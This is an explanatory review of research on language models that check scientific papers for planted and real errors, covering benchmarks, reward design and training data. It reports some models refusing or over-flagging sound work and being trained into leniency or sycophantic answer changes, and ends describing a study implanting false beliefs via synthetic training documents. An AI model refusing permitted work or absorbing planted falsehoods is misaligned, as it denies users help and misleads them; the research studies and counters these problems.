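Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 real errors from 83 recent papers in ten fields. Their benchmark, SPOT, includes only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged, 32 of which led to retractions. The team gave each model a paper's full text and images and asked it to list every error. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did best but found only 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one in the benchmark.

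The results depended heavily on the type of error. Given four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the 27 reused or manipulated images. GPT-4.1, which found far fewer errors overall, caught 44.4% of those images.

Real errors are slow to collect, so Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to plant errors in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each of the 713 test cases contains one error that undermines a main claim of the paper. GPT-5, then a few months old, was best at finding the errors. It included the planted error in 39.1% of cases when it could name ten suspicious passages, and in 19.2% when it could name three.

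These scores probably understate how well GPT-5 would do on ordinary errors. Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model that planted it could later find, along with others that looked too easy. Only about 7% of the errors GPT-5 wrote remained.

### Planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested newer models and also measured false alarms. They took 15 astrophysics preprints posted in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints posted in July 2026, all after the training cutoff of every model in the study. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies, each with four planted errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one general error. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total.

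The errors came in three levels of severity. These examples are from the astrophysics papers:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A figure of 14.3% from another paper becomes 16.5% | Observations become predictions from simulations | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Number | The abstract has 0.35 where the body has 0.34 | A 200-fold speed-up cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes, when it should be 4 | 40% of cases are impossible and "the remaining 75%" are acceptable |
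| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | A sum becomes a product | A formula adds a mass to quantities without units |
| General | "Affect" replaces "effect" | The text mentions "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere else | The abstract contradicts the body about computing costs |

An outsider could catch many of these flaws by comparing two passages or doing one division. Others, such as the wrong sign, require following the mathematics.

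The team compared twelve reviewing systems, built mostly on three models from the first half of 2026: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model reviewed the papers in a single response, without tools. The team also tested Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. The team's own system, SKEPTHICAL, combines models from all three companies and requires them to run specific checks. Three other language models judged whether each review identified each planted error.

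These are the detection rates for SKEPTHICAL and for the other systems when they had detailed reviewing instructions. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning:

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% / 27% | 58% / 58% | 45% / 62% | 36% / 58% | 37% / 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% / 58% | 79% / 84% | 55% / 78% | 58% / 69% | 53% / 72% |
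| Claude Code | 27% / 60% | 91% / 87% | 71% / 71% | 56% / 76% | 61% / 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% / 58% | 80% / 91% | 76% / 91% | 73% / 84% | 61% / 81% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 47% / 53% | 80% / 91% | 74% / 78% | 82% / 84% | 71% / 77% |

With only 15 papers per field, the totals are uncertain by about five to nine percentage points and most of the other figures by more than ten. The judging may also have been slightly generous. One of the researchers checked 132 of the decisions on one paper without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with them on 127. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

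More severe errors were usually easier to find. Across the ten stronger systems, the average detection rate for numerical errors in astrophysics rose from 54% for subtle ones to 72% for blatant ones. For citation errors, it rose from 9% to 24%. In the blatant citation errors, the paper reversed its source's conclusion or attributed an unrelated topic to it. The general errors were an exception. The systems found 54% of the subtle ones, such as typos, but only 41% of the clear ones, which included mentions of evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper.

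### How much the instructions matter

The table shows the models close to their best. When the prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and GPT-5.5 found 61%. The detailed instructions, almost 6,000 words long, listed what to check and how. In astrophysics, they more than tripled Gemini's rate and raised Claude's to 53%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's. They helped all three models in machine learning.

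Much of the benefit came from just naming the kinds of error. A 471-word prompt that did little more than this raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics to 69%, higher than with the full instructions. But with the short prompt, 17% to 27% of the models' complaints about clean astrophysics papers were clearly false, compared with 3% to 6% with the full instructions. Naming an error type seems to encourage a model to report examples of it, while the full instructions may have helped it reject false complaints.

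Weaker models also catch more errors when the prompt asks for verification. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), such a prompt raised the detection rate of two older open models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, from 12.1% to 22.2% on 145 manuscript errors. A low score may therefore partly reflect a vague request, and someone who asks a chatbot whether a paper is good may get a much worse check than these models can provide.

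### What running code adds

A language model can make arithmetic mistakes when it calculates in text, but if it writes a short program, the computer does the calculation exactly. In astrophysics, giving Claude Opus 4.7 the tools in Claude Code raised its detection rate for numerical errors from 79% to 91%, and for mathematical errors from 55% to 71%. The instructions were the same, so the tools and the chance to work in several steps probably explain the difference.

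For machine learning papers, the tools made no clear difference to either rate. These papers typically had five equations instead of 12, so a program had less to check.

Tools helped only when the instructions led the agent to use them. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 longer programs while reviewing the astrophysics papers with detailed instructions, but none with the one-sentence prompt. With that shorter prompt, it found 42% of the numerical errors, compared with 56% for the same model without tools.

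SKEPTHICAL makes the calculations compulsory:

1. Two models from different companies separately list the numerical statements in the paper, quoting the passage that contains each number.
2. A program keeps only the statements on which both lists agree.
3. Another model reads each quoted passage, without seeing the number the first two reported, and states which number it contains.
4. If all three agree, a program does the arithmetic, for example by adding up a column or checking that percentages total 100.

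This procedure keeps misread or invented numbers from causing false alarms, but it can't catch errors in statements that nobody listed. Such unlisted statements were the main reason its numerical checks missed errors. A model then reads the whole paper for inconsistencies these checks can't cover.

GPT-5.5 ran no code but found 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, the same share as SKEPTHICAL. But SKEPTHICAL provides a calculation that an editor can repeat, while an editor given only GPT-5.5's conclusion has to do the calculation from scratch.

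### What reading the cited papers adds

SKEPTHICAL picks out up to ten of the most important statements that depend on other papers, then up to three more that look suspicious. It downloads the cited papers from arXiv. A model then compares each statement with its source and must not use any other information about the subject.

In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. Most of the errors SKEPTHICAL missed were in statements it hadn't selected for checking.

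The advantage disappeared in machine learning. SKEPTHICAL's rate barely changed, at 53%, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each reached 58% without opening any sources. To find out why, Zubeldia and colleagues sorted the errors by what a reader would need to know to catch them. In machine learning, someone familiar with the field could reject 14 of the 45 citation errors from memory, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper. Astrophysics had only four such errors.

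Together, the three models without tools found 16.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4% in machine learning. The mix of error types explains about a quarter of the difference. With the same mix as in astrophysics, the models would still have found 39.6% of the machine-learning errors. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to the models knowing the machine-learning literature better, because the models also caught more of the errors that seemed to require reading the source.

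This explanation is plausible but not certain. Claude sorted the errors in a single pass, and different models planted them in the two fields, so the machine-learning errors may have been easier in other ways. SKEPTHICAL's nearly constant rate is some evidence against that, since easier errors should have raised its rate too.

If the explanation is right, a model's score in a field it knows well is a poor guide to how well it will check citations in other fields. In machine learning, a model can rely on its knowledge of the literature instead of reading the source, but a model reviewing a soil survey may know few of the cited papers and would then need to retrieve them.

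SKEPTHICAL's overall lead is also less impressive than it looks in the table. It found only 1.7 percentage points more of the astrophysics errors than GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with detailed instructions typically cost about $0.55 and took two minutes.

### False alarms

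SKEPTHICAL reported 106 problems, about seven per paper, in the 15 clean astrophysics papers, which had no planted flaws. The judges considered only 2.8% of these problems clearly false, and the figure was below 10% for most other systems in the study.

These percentages are shares of complaints, not of sound papers, so they are not false-alarm rates. If a system finds something to criticise in almost every paper, a reader can't tell bad papers from good ones by whether it complains. The reader has to look at what each complaint is about and how serious it is.

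The low percentages may also understate how often the complaints were false. The team counted a complaint as false only if it was clearly wrong, and put doubtful ones in a separate category. The judges agreed only moderately on complaints about general issues, and no person checked their decisions about false alarms.

Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. The judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. Mathematical complaints are also the most likely to mislead, because a non-specialist can't easily tell which ones are wrong.

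The clean copies also make o3's score on SPOT harder to interpret. Son and colleagues counted every complaint that didn't match a listed error as false, arguing that other errors were very unlikely. If ordinary papers contain several errors each, some of the complaints counted as false may have been correct.

### Missing information

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors covered statistics, measurement, claims about cause and effect, and how far the results apply to other people. The models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information, such as the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

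Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, before the release of the GPT-6 models. These are some of the results:

| System | Errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 52 | 227 |
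| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 |

The best score is well above the roughly 30% of planted errors that human reviewers found in the *BMJ* trial, but the papers and errors were different. It is close to the best score in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which was 71.6% according to Litvak. That study planted errors in 74 papers from eight subjects, including genomics and econometrics.

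Systems that made more comments generally found more of the planted errors. Litvak didn't check whether the other comments were right, so we can't tell from the table which system is most useful. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made about 70 comments per paper, and an author would have to read about 11 of them for each planted error it found.

Combining the systems helped considerably, because they missed different errors. Together they found 93 of the 100. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Similarly, Zubeldia and colleagues found that SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code caught the same citation and numerical errors hardly more often than would be expected by chance. But combining reviews also combines their false alarms. The 11 systems on Litvak's full leaderboard produced 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

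All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak deleted from a paper the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and the assurance that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked.

Nothing in the text draws attention to a deleted statement, as with the hospital names missing from the Surgisphere paper. Litvak cites an earlier benchmark in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when given both the original and the shortened document.

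These omissions may not all count as errors, since many honest papers lack the same statements. A model that flagged every omission would also write even longer reviews. Going through a checklist such as INSPECT-SR item by item might work better, because each question gives the model something specific to look for, but Litvak didn't test this.

Newer models are better at finding flaws, but they still miss some. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test on 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, but got only 42.0% exactly right, including their severity. It found every known issue in 92 of the papers. Eleven models combined found 90% of the issues. On average, models found half of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the claims in the prose that went beyond what was proved.

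### Choosing the sounder experiment

A paper can be complete and consistent and still describe an experiment that can't support its conclusion. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether models notice such flaws. They summarised experiments from leading machine-learning conferences and had a model make a second version of each summary with one flaw added. For example, the altered version might describe tuning a system on the same data later used to test it, which makes the system look better than it is. The typical summary was about 1,050 words long, and the typical change affected only 2% of the text.

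The test contains 1,858 pairs of designs. Models had to choose the sounder design in each pair, and saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A model that guessed would be right both times for 25% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. Counting the refusals as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. Both models date from 2026 and have newer versions.

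Some of the remaining mistakes are probably due to errors in the benchmark. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed a sample of pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that the added flaw was real and important in 86% of the full set. A model that judged all of those correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 90%. The team had also removed pairs that were easy for several models, so scores would have been higher on a random selection.

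Many models changed their answers when the order of the two designs changed. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, chose correctly about 66% of the time but was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. When a model was right in only one order, it was usually the one with the original design first. The models' explanations in those cases usually identified the added flaw, so they weren't just choosing the first option. With the order reversed, they gave the flaw too little weight or even defended it.

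The models' explanations for their wrong choices show what they relied on instead. Some treated detail as a sign of quality. One model noticed that a design leaked information it should have kept hidden, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. Others favoured a flawed design because it followed common practice in its field. In another case, a model criticised a design for leaving out failed runs, then praised the same omission when the order changed.

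Both habits would be a problem when a model reads unfamiliar work. Someone who invents a study can add as much procedural detail as they like and copy the field's usual methods. A genuine study with an unusual method may look worse by comparison. The benchmark covers only experimental designs in machine learning, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen with finished papers.

Models did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Longer reasoning also improved every model in this part of the study, although it often hadn't helped with the nonsense questions in BullshitBench. One possible reason is that the models here only had to make a judgement and had no other task to complete. In Litvak's results, GPT-5.5's score rose from 66 to 71 with high reasoning, but the older GPT-5.4's fell from 60 to 56.

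A reviewer normally sees only one version of an experiment. Every model did worse when it scored each design separately from 0 to 100 than when it compared the two versions directly. With separate scoring, Claude Opus 5 gave the original a higher score in 68.8% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairwise results therefore overstate how well a model would judge a single proposal.

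### Errors and fabrication

Nearly all these results concern flaws that could be honest mistakes. The planted errors are in papers about real work, and the rest of the paper often contradicts them. Models are best at finding such contradictions, but a careful fabricator can avoid them. Among the planted or acknowledged errors tested, the closest to fabrication are the references to non-existent evidence that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, and SPOT's reused or manipulated images, some of which may have been accidents.

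*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested o3 on 50 invented papers and 50 real ones. The model flagged 98% of the invented papers but also 84% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Zubeldia and colleagues, Litvak, and Ebadian and colleagues did not run a comparable test on the newer models.

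## Training a model to apply the checks

A developer who wants a model to use the investigators' checks has to teach it both to object when a check fails and to leave sound text alone. A model like o3, which flagged most of the real papers as well as the invented ones, does not need to flag more text. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on these checks and tested it on claims in a prompt. The closest experiments train models to find errors in papers, notice missing information in a question, respond to criticism or recognise invented tables. Together they cover most of the steps such a project would need.

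### The answer to aim for

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a soil survey that reports a mean of 3.45 earthworms per sample in 30 samples. A good answer would give the summary and then a short note that does four things:

1. It names the failed check. The mean fails the GRIM test, because earthworms come in whole numbers.
2. It shows the working. 103/30 is 3.43 and 104/30 is 3.47, so no total gives 3.45.
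3. It gives a probability. One impossible mean is weak evidence, so the chance that somebody invented the data rises only from a base rate of 3% to about 6%. A reporting slip is much more likely.
4. It says what would settle the question. If the researchers lost one sample, the mean is fine, because 100/29 is 3.45. The user could ask how many samples they counted.

The working lets the user check the objection and lets a program score it during training. The probability separates the claim that a number is wrong from the claim that somebody made it up.

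If the survey gives 3.47 instead, the model should give only the summary, because users soon learn to ignore a model that adds a warning to every document.

A model can easily lose the "if" in the fourth part during training. *ActReview* (2026) describes a model trained to write peer reviews. Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning reduced the number of criticisms that the reviewed paper didn't support, but the model may still have been too quick to prescribe a single remedy. *ActReview* recommends that future training explicitly reward conditional language.

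### Building the examples

The safest examples are matched pairs, two copies of a text that differ only in whether a check fails. One copy of the soil survey might have a mean of 3.47 and the other 3.45. The model can't tell them apart by subject, writing style or the authors' country, so it has to do the division. The BMJ classifier may have relied on such cues with cancer papers.

If the developer edits only the flawed copies, the model may learn to recognise traces of editing instead of the flaws. It is better to edit the sound copies too. For instance, the developer could change the original 3.47 to an impossible value, 3.45, in the flawed copy and to another possible value, 3.43, in the sound one.

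The flaws can come from three main sources:

| Source | What the developer knows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Exactly which passage is wrong | The errors may be unlike those people make |
| Retracted papers | The journal withdrew the paper | The text may show no sign of the reason |
| Invented terms | The term has no established meaning | The model may learn to reject any unfamiliar term |

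Planted errors are the easiest to produce in bulk, because a language model can insert them. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) includes a prompt for generating errors that are hard to find but that a professional reviewer could clearly identify from the paper alone. The second condition matters most, because if nothing else in the paper constrains a changed number, the altered copy is as consistent as the original, and training on it rewards guessing.

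The choice of model to plant the errors matters too. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used eight. In one set of tests, detectors found 62% of the errors planted by GPT-5 but only 43% of those planted by Grok 4. Models also tended to be more precise on errors they had planted themselves. A developer who used only one model might therefore train a detector to recognize that model's error patterns rather than errors in general.

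Retracted papers contain real fabrication, including some that got past reviewers, but the retraction label applies to the whole paper. As Cole and colleagues' retracted trials showed, the reason for retraction may not be misconduct, and the text may contain no visible contradiction. Training a model to object to such a paper teaches it to make up a reason. Before using a retracted paper for training, someone should identify the fault and confirm that the text reveals it.

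*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a similar step on mathematical solutions. Its validators learned from possible errors that a model had identified in solutions already known to be wrong. When the researchers checked each possible error before training on it, the validators caught 89.6% of invalid solutions on one test, compared with 84.8% without the check. Both versions wrongly rejected about 5% of valid solutions. The gains on two other tests were smaller, at 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points.

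Another drawback of a famous retraction is that the model may recall the scandal without checking anything. Papers retracted after the model's training cutoff avoid this problem.

Training on questions with invented terms can teach a model to notice plausible nonsense, but these questions need to be paired with ones about real terms that sound just as odd. For example, a request about a board's "fiduciary intensity", an invented term, could be paired with one about a "fiduciary out", a real clause in merger agreements. BullshitBench has no such pairs, so training only on questions like the ones it contains would reward a model for rejecting everything.

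The sound copies need checking as well. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes tests in which an automated auditor correctly flagged several items that the researchers had meant to be clean. One report, for example, claimed a run that was not in any of the files. If training penalises correct flags like these, the model learns to overlook real problems.

A developer can also use the sources in sequence. *CECOR* (2026) trained a model to correct false statements, first by fine-tuning it on synthetic errors and then by reinforcement learning on false claims from fact-checking collections. A model that checks papers could similarly learn the method from planted errors, then train on a smaller set of confirmed real cases.

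### Choosing the reward

Fine-tuning on good answers teaches the model the answer format and how to show its working. Reinforcement learning then needs a score for each answer the model produces, and the scoring method determines how sure the model must be before it objects.

Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct flag, loses 3 for a false alarm and gets nothing for staying silent. If the probability that the text is flawed is p, flagging it earns on average:

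p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

If a correct flag earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, flagging has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. With a penalty of b points, the threshold is b/(1 + b), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

The threshold changes with the scoring rule. If the model also loses a point for missing a flaw, staying silent loses p points on average, and flagging scores better when p is above 60%. If it instead earns a point for correctly passing a sound text, flagging scores better only when p is above 80%. The developer should award the point for a flag only when the answer identifies the actual flaw. Otherwise a model can earn it with a false complaint about a text that is flawed somewhere else.

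The model's stated probability that a text is fabricated needs a separate score. A common choice is to deduct the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for fabricated and 0 for genuine. The average deduction is smallest when the stated probability matches the true frequency. If 30% of similar texts are fabricated, a model that outputs 30% loses 0.21 on average, compared with 0.46 for an output of 80% and 0.30 for an output of 0%.

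A reward that counts only one kind of mistake fails badly, as Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, demonstrated. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to list serious problems in machine-learning papers. The full reward combined precision, the share of the model's criticisms that were both correct and serious, with coverage, the share of known serious problems that it found. The team then removed parts of the reward:

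| Reward | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47% | 51% |
| No credit for coverage | 65% | 10% |
| No check that criticisms are correct | 13% | 53% |

The model missed nine in ten of the known problems when it received no credit for coverage. Without the check on correctness, it found slightly more of them, but about seven in eight of its criticisms were wrong or trivial.

Indirect rewards can also make a critic too lenient or too harsh. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to comment on another model's answers to maths problems, and at first scored it by whether the other model's revised answer was right. Both failures occurred, depending on the exact reward formula. The solution was to reward the critic first for correct verdicts on both right and wrong answers, and then for useful comments.

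### Correcting for the base rate

Matched pairs make half of the training examples flawed, which is far more than a model will meet in use. A model trained on them learns to give probabilities that are right for that mixture. If it says there is an 80% chance that a paper is fabricated, but only 3% of papers in use are, the developer can correct the figure in four steps:

1. Convert 80% to odds, which gives 4 to 1.
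2. Divide by the odds in the training data. These were 1 to 1, so the result is a likelihood ratio of 4.
3. Multiply by the real odds of 3 to 97, which gives 12 to 97.
4. Convert back to a probability: 12/109, or about 11%.

The reward needs the same correction. On half-flawed data, a threshold of 75% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3. Where only 3% of papers are fabricated, the same ratio would lead the model to flag papers that have only about an 8% chance of being fabricated. Keeping the threshold at 75% in use would require raising the training penalty for a false alarm from 3 points to 97, and the model would probably then learn to flag almost nothing. Training with a moderate penalty, correcting the probability afterwards and applying the threshold to the corrected figure is more practical.

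High precision on artificial data can be just as misleading. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection* (2026) tested a method that looks for values unlike those in similar papers. The researchers made 168 synthetic papers and gave a quarter of them values three to five times outside the normal range. The method flagged all 42 corrupted papers and 11 of the 126 sound ones (9%), so 79% of its flags were right. If only 3% of papers were corrupted and the error rates stayed the same, about 26% of its flags would be right.

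The correction works only if the fabricated papers the model meets in use resemble those in its training, and it requires a base rate that nobody knows. A journal can estimate one from its own investigations, but a chatbot receives documents from everywhere. The chatbot could instead tell the user how strong the evidence is, for example that a signal multiplies the odds of fabrication by about four, and give the resulting probability for a stated base rate.

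### Models trained to find errors in papers

Tu and colleagues carried out the most direct test of planted errors as training data. They took 220 papers that three leading AI conferences had selected for talks in 2025, and had the eight models plant 10 to 20 errors in each. The errors ranged from honest-looking mistakes to misrepresentation. After filtering out failed attempts, they trained small open models on 5,161 altered sections from two of the conferences, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. They tested the models on 1,209 altered sections from the third:

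| Model | Planted errors found | Reported errors that matched a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning as well | 56.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 20.5% |

The two large models, both from 2025, found more errors but also reported many that didn't match the planted ones. The small trained model's higher precision is less impressive than it looks, because the test sections contained only 1.11 planted errors on average. Based on the percentages, the trained model appears to have reported about one error per section, Gemini about three and Claude more than four. When Tu and colleagues limited every model to one error per section, the trained model found 52.3% of the planted errors and Gemini 48.0%. Much of what the trained model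 learned may have been how many errors to report.

Every section in training and testing contained an error, and the reward deducted 0.8 points for an empty answer, so the model had no chance to learn when to report no errors. The test cannot measure a false-alarm rate, but the model would probably find something to criticise even in a sound section. Adding unaltered sections and rewarding empty answers to them would be a simple remedy.

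In a later outside test, Zubeldia and colleagues included the project's most elaborate workflow, in which several agents divide up the review. It found only 2.3% of their planted errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning, or about nine of 357 in total. This result doesn't show how the small trained detectors would have done, because Tu and colleagues had designed the workflow around large general-purpose models and trained the detectors as a cheaper replacement. But it shows that success on a team's own planted errors may not extend to another team's.

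Ryu and colleagues used real criticisms instead of planted errors. They collected 23,215 of them, about 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5.4 judge each one. It judged 27% to be both correct and serious, and found that 45% did not rest on clearly correct premises. A model trained only to imitate reviewers would therefore learn to raise many false alarms.

Training raised Qwen3-4B's precision from 11% to 47% and its coverage from 30% to 51%. Claude Opus 5, a far larger model, covered 74% of the known problems but had a precision of only 29%. GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded this test, which could have favoured the trained model. But the trained model kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading, and training also improved its results on papers from Nature journals. The team left out criticisms that relied on other publications, so the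 training didn't teach the model to check references.

### Models trained to question a request

Finding a flaw in a review is easier than interrupting a task to mention one. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, trained models to interrupt when a question lacks a necessary fact. They started with solvable problems and had a model map the steps from the given facts to the answer. They then removed or altered one fact that the answer depended on, and rewrote the problem so that it still read naturally. This produced 120,000 examples. Their method, ACA-RL, scores five kinds of response:

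| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1.0 |
| Gives an answer that depends on the missing fact, such as a formula | 0.6 |
| Says that the question can't be answered | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Makes up the missing fact without saying so | −1.0 |

About 30% of the training questions lacked a fact. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on 274 new questions with missing facts, and on ordinary school maths problems:

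| Training | Score on missing facts | Ordinary problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Also rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| ACA-RL | 51.7 | 91.5% |

The second row may matter most, because rewarding only right answers made the model better at maths but much worse at noticing when a question had no answer. This supports Gostev's guess that models accept nonsense because developers train them so heavily to complete tasks.

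On questions with missing facts, ACA-RL scored only slightly higher than the simpler "I don't know" training, although the gap was wider for a larger model (57.2 to 49.4). Models trained with ACA-RL also lost less ability on ordinary problems. When half of the training questions lacked a fact, scores on missing facts rose further, but general reasoning got worse. GPT-5 graded the responses using the same five categories as the training reward, so the scores measure how well the models learned the behaviour their trainers wanted, which may differ from what users find helpful.

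Fine-tuning worked on Chen and colleagues' drug-name requests, but that task was easier because the models already had the relevant fact. In an unfamiliar field, a model would also have to work out or look up what is wrong.

A user may then dispute the model's objection, and the model has to decide whether to keep it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models to handle this kind of pressure. Each model answered a science question, received a comment that opposed, supported or neutrally questioned its answer, and then answered again. Mixing the comments kept the model from simply learning that criticism means "change your answer". The reward depended on both answers:

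| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the final answer didn't help the larger model, which scored 45.03%.

The complete system was more accurate on average, but it abandoned right answers on 4.6% of questions, up from 2.7% for the original larger model. The increase came from a separate model that Xu and colleagues added to settle the final answer. Without it, the trained model abandoned right answers on 1.7% of questions, but it also corrected fewer wrong ones, 8.1% instead of 13.5%. For a model that checks claims, giving up a correct answer could mean withdrawing a sound objection or rejecting a true result,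 so the version without the separate model might be the better choice despite its lower overall accuracy.

### Learning what real tables look like

A model can also learn signals that no investigator would calculate by hand. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, looked for fabricated results in papers on language processing. They reasoned that AI can easily copy the labels of a scientific table but has more trouble inventing suitable numbers. Their method uses a language model to measure perplexity, which is low when a text is typical of what the model has seen and high when it is unusual:

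1. Hide the table's numbers and measure the perplexity of its title, headings and row labels.
2. Keep only the numbers, split into digits, and measure their perplexity.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second. A large difference means that unusual numbers appear under conventional labels.

Huang and colleagues combined this difference with simpler features, such as repeated values, neatly sorted columns and the number of decimal places. They trained a random forest on these features using 1,012 genuine papers and 976 fake ones generated by GPT-4o, holding some back for testing.

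The detector gave a fabricated paper a higher score than a genuine one in 98.7% of possible pairs. At the chosen setting, it caught 93% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 17. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye rated the fabricated table as more suspect in only 66% of pairs.

Most of the accuracy came from the simpler features. A classifier that used only the perplexity measures, computed with GPT-2, caught 37% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine ones. When the team added the other features to the same kind of classifier, it caught 86% and wrongly flagged 3%. Invented tables tended to be too tidy, much like data that people fabricate.

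But GPT-4o wrote all the fabricated papers and people wrote all the genuine ones, so the detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. It caught far fewer papers fabricated by a newer model. A fairer test would include papers in which AI wrote up real experiments. Unlike a failed GRIM test, the score also doesn't identify a specific problem that an author could respond to.

### Training or tools

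A developer could instead give an ordinary model a calculator, statcheck and a search engine. Programs do arithmetic exactly, and a search can find sources that didn't exist when the model was trained. But somebody still has to choose what to put into them:

| Check | What the model must do | What a tool does better |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | Find the mean, the sample size and the number of questions behind each score | Work out which means are possible |
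| p-values | Notice a one-sided or corrected test | Recalculate p |
| References | Choose the claims that matter and compare them with their sources | Find and open the cited work |
| Terms | Notice a combination that makes no sense | Search for established uses |

Most false alarms from GRIM come from misreading the study, for example by mistaking a four-question average for the answer to a single question. Correct arithmetic can't prevent that mistake, but matched pairs could cover it. Both studies in a pair would report the same mean, which would be impossible for a single question but possible for an average of four.

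Training also affects whether the model uses its tools. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Claude Code ran longer checks only when they gave it detailed instructions, which ordinary users rarely write. A developer could reward correct verdicts on tasks that require calculation or search. Rewarding tool use itself would be a mistake, because the model could earn rewards by running useless calculations.

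*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* recommends having the model name the evidence and code verify it. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) gives some support for combining the two. It tested ways of finding wrong values in an artificial dataset of materials measurements. Checks based on physical laws were precise but applied to few records, while a language model caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Combined with a comparison of repeated measurements, the two methods found 81% of the errors, and 85% of their flags were correct.

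A model with tools still has to judge its sources, since a search for a made-up disease such as bixonimania can return the preprints that introduced it. Newer models may need calculators less, but their users still benefit from a calculation they can repeat. Training is therefore best used to teach the model which checks a text needs and how to interpret the results, leaving the calculations and lookups to software.

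### How training can implant the falsehoods

A dataset of invented claims could teach the model to believe them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how training implants false beliefs. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

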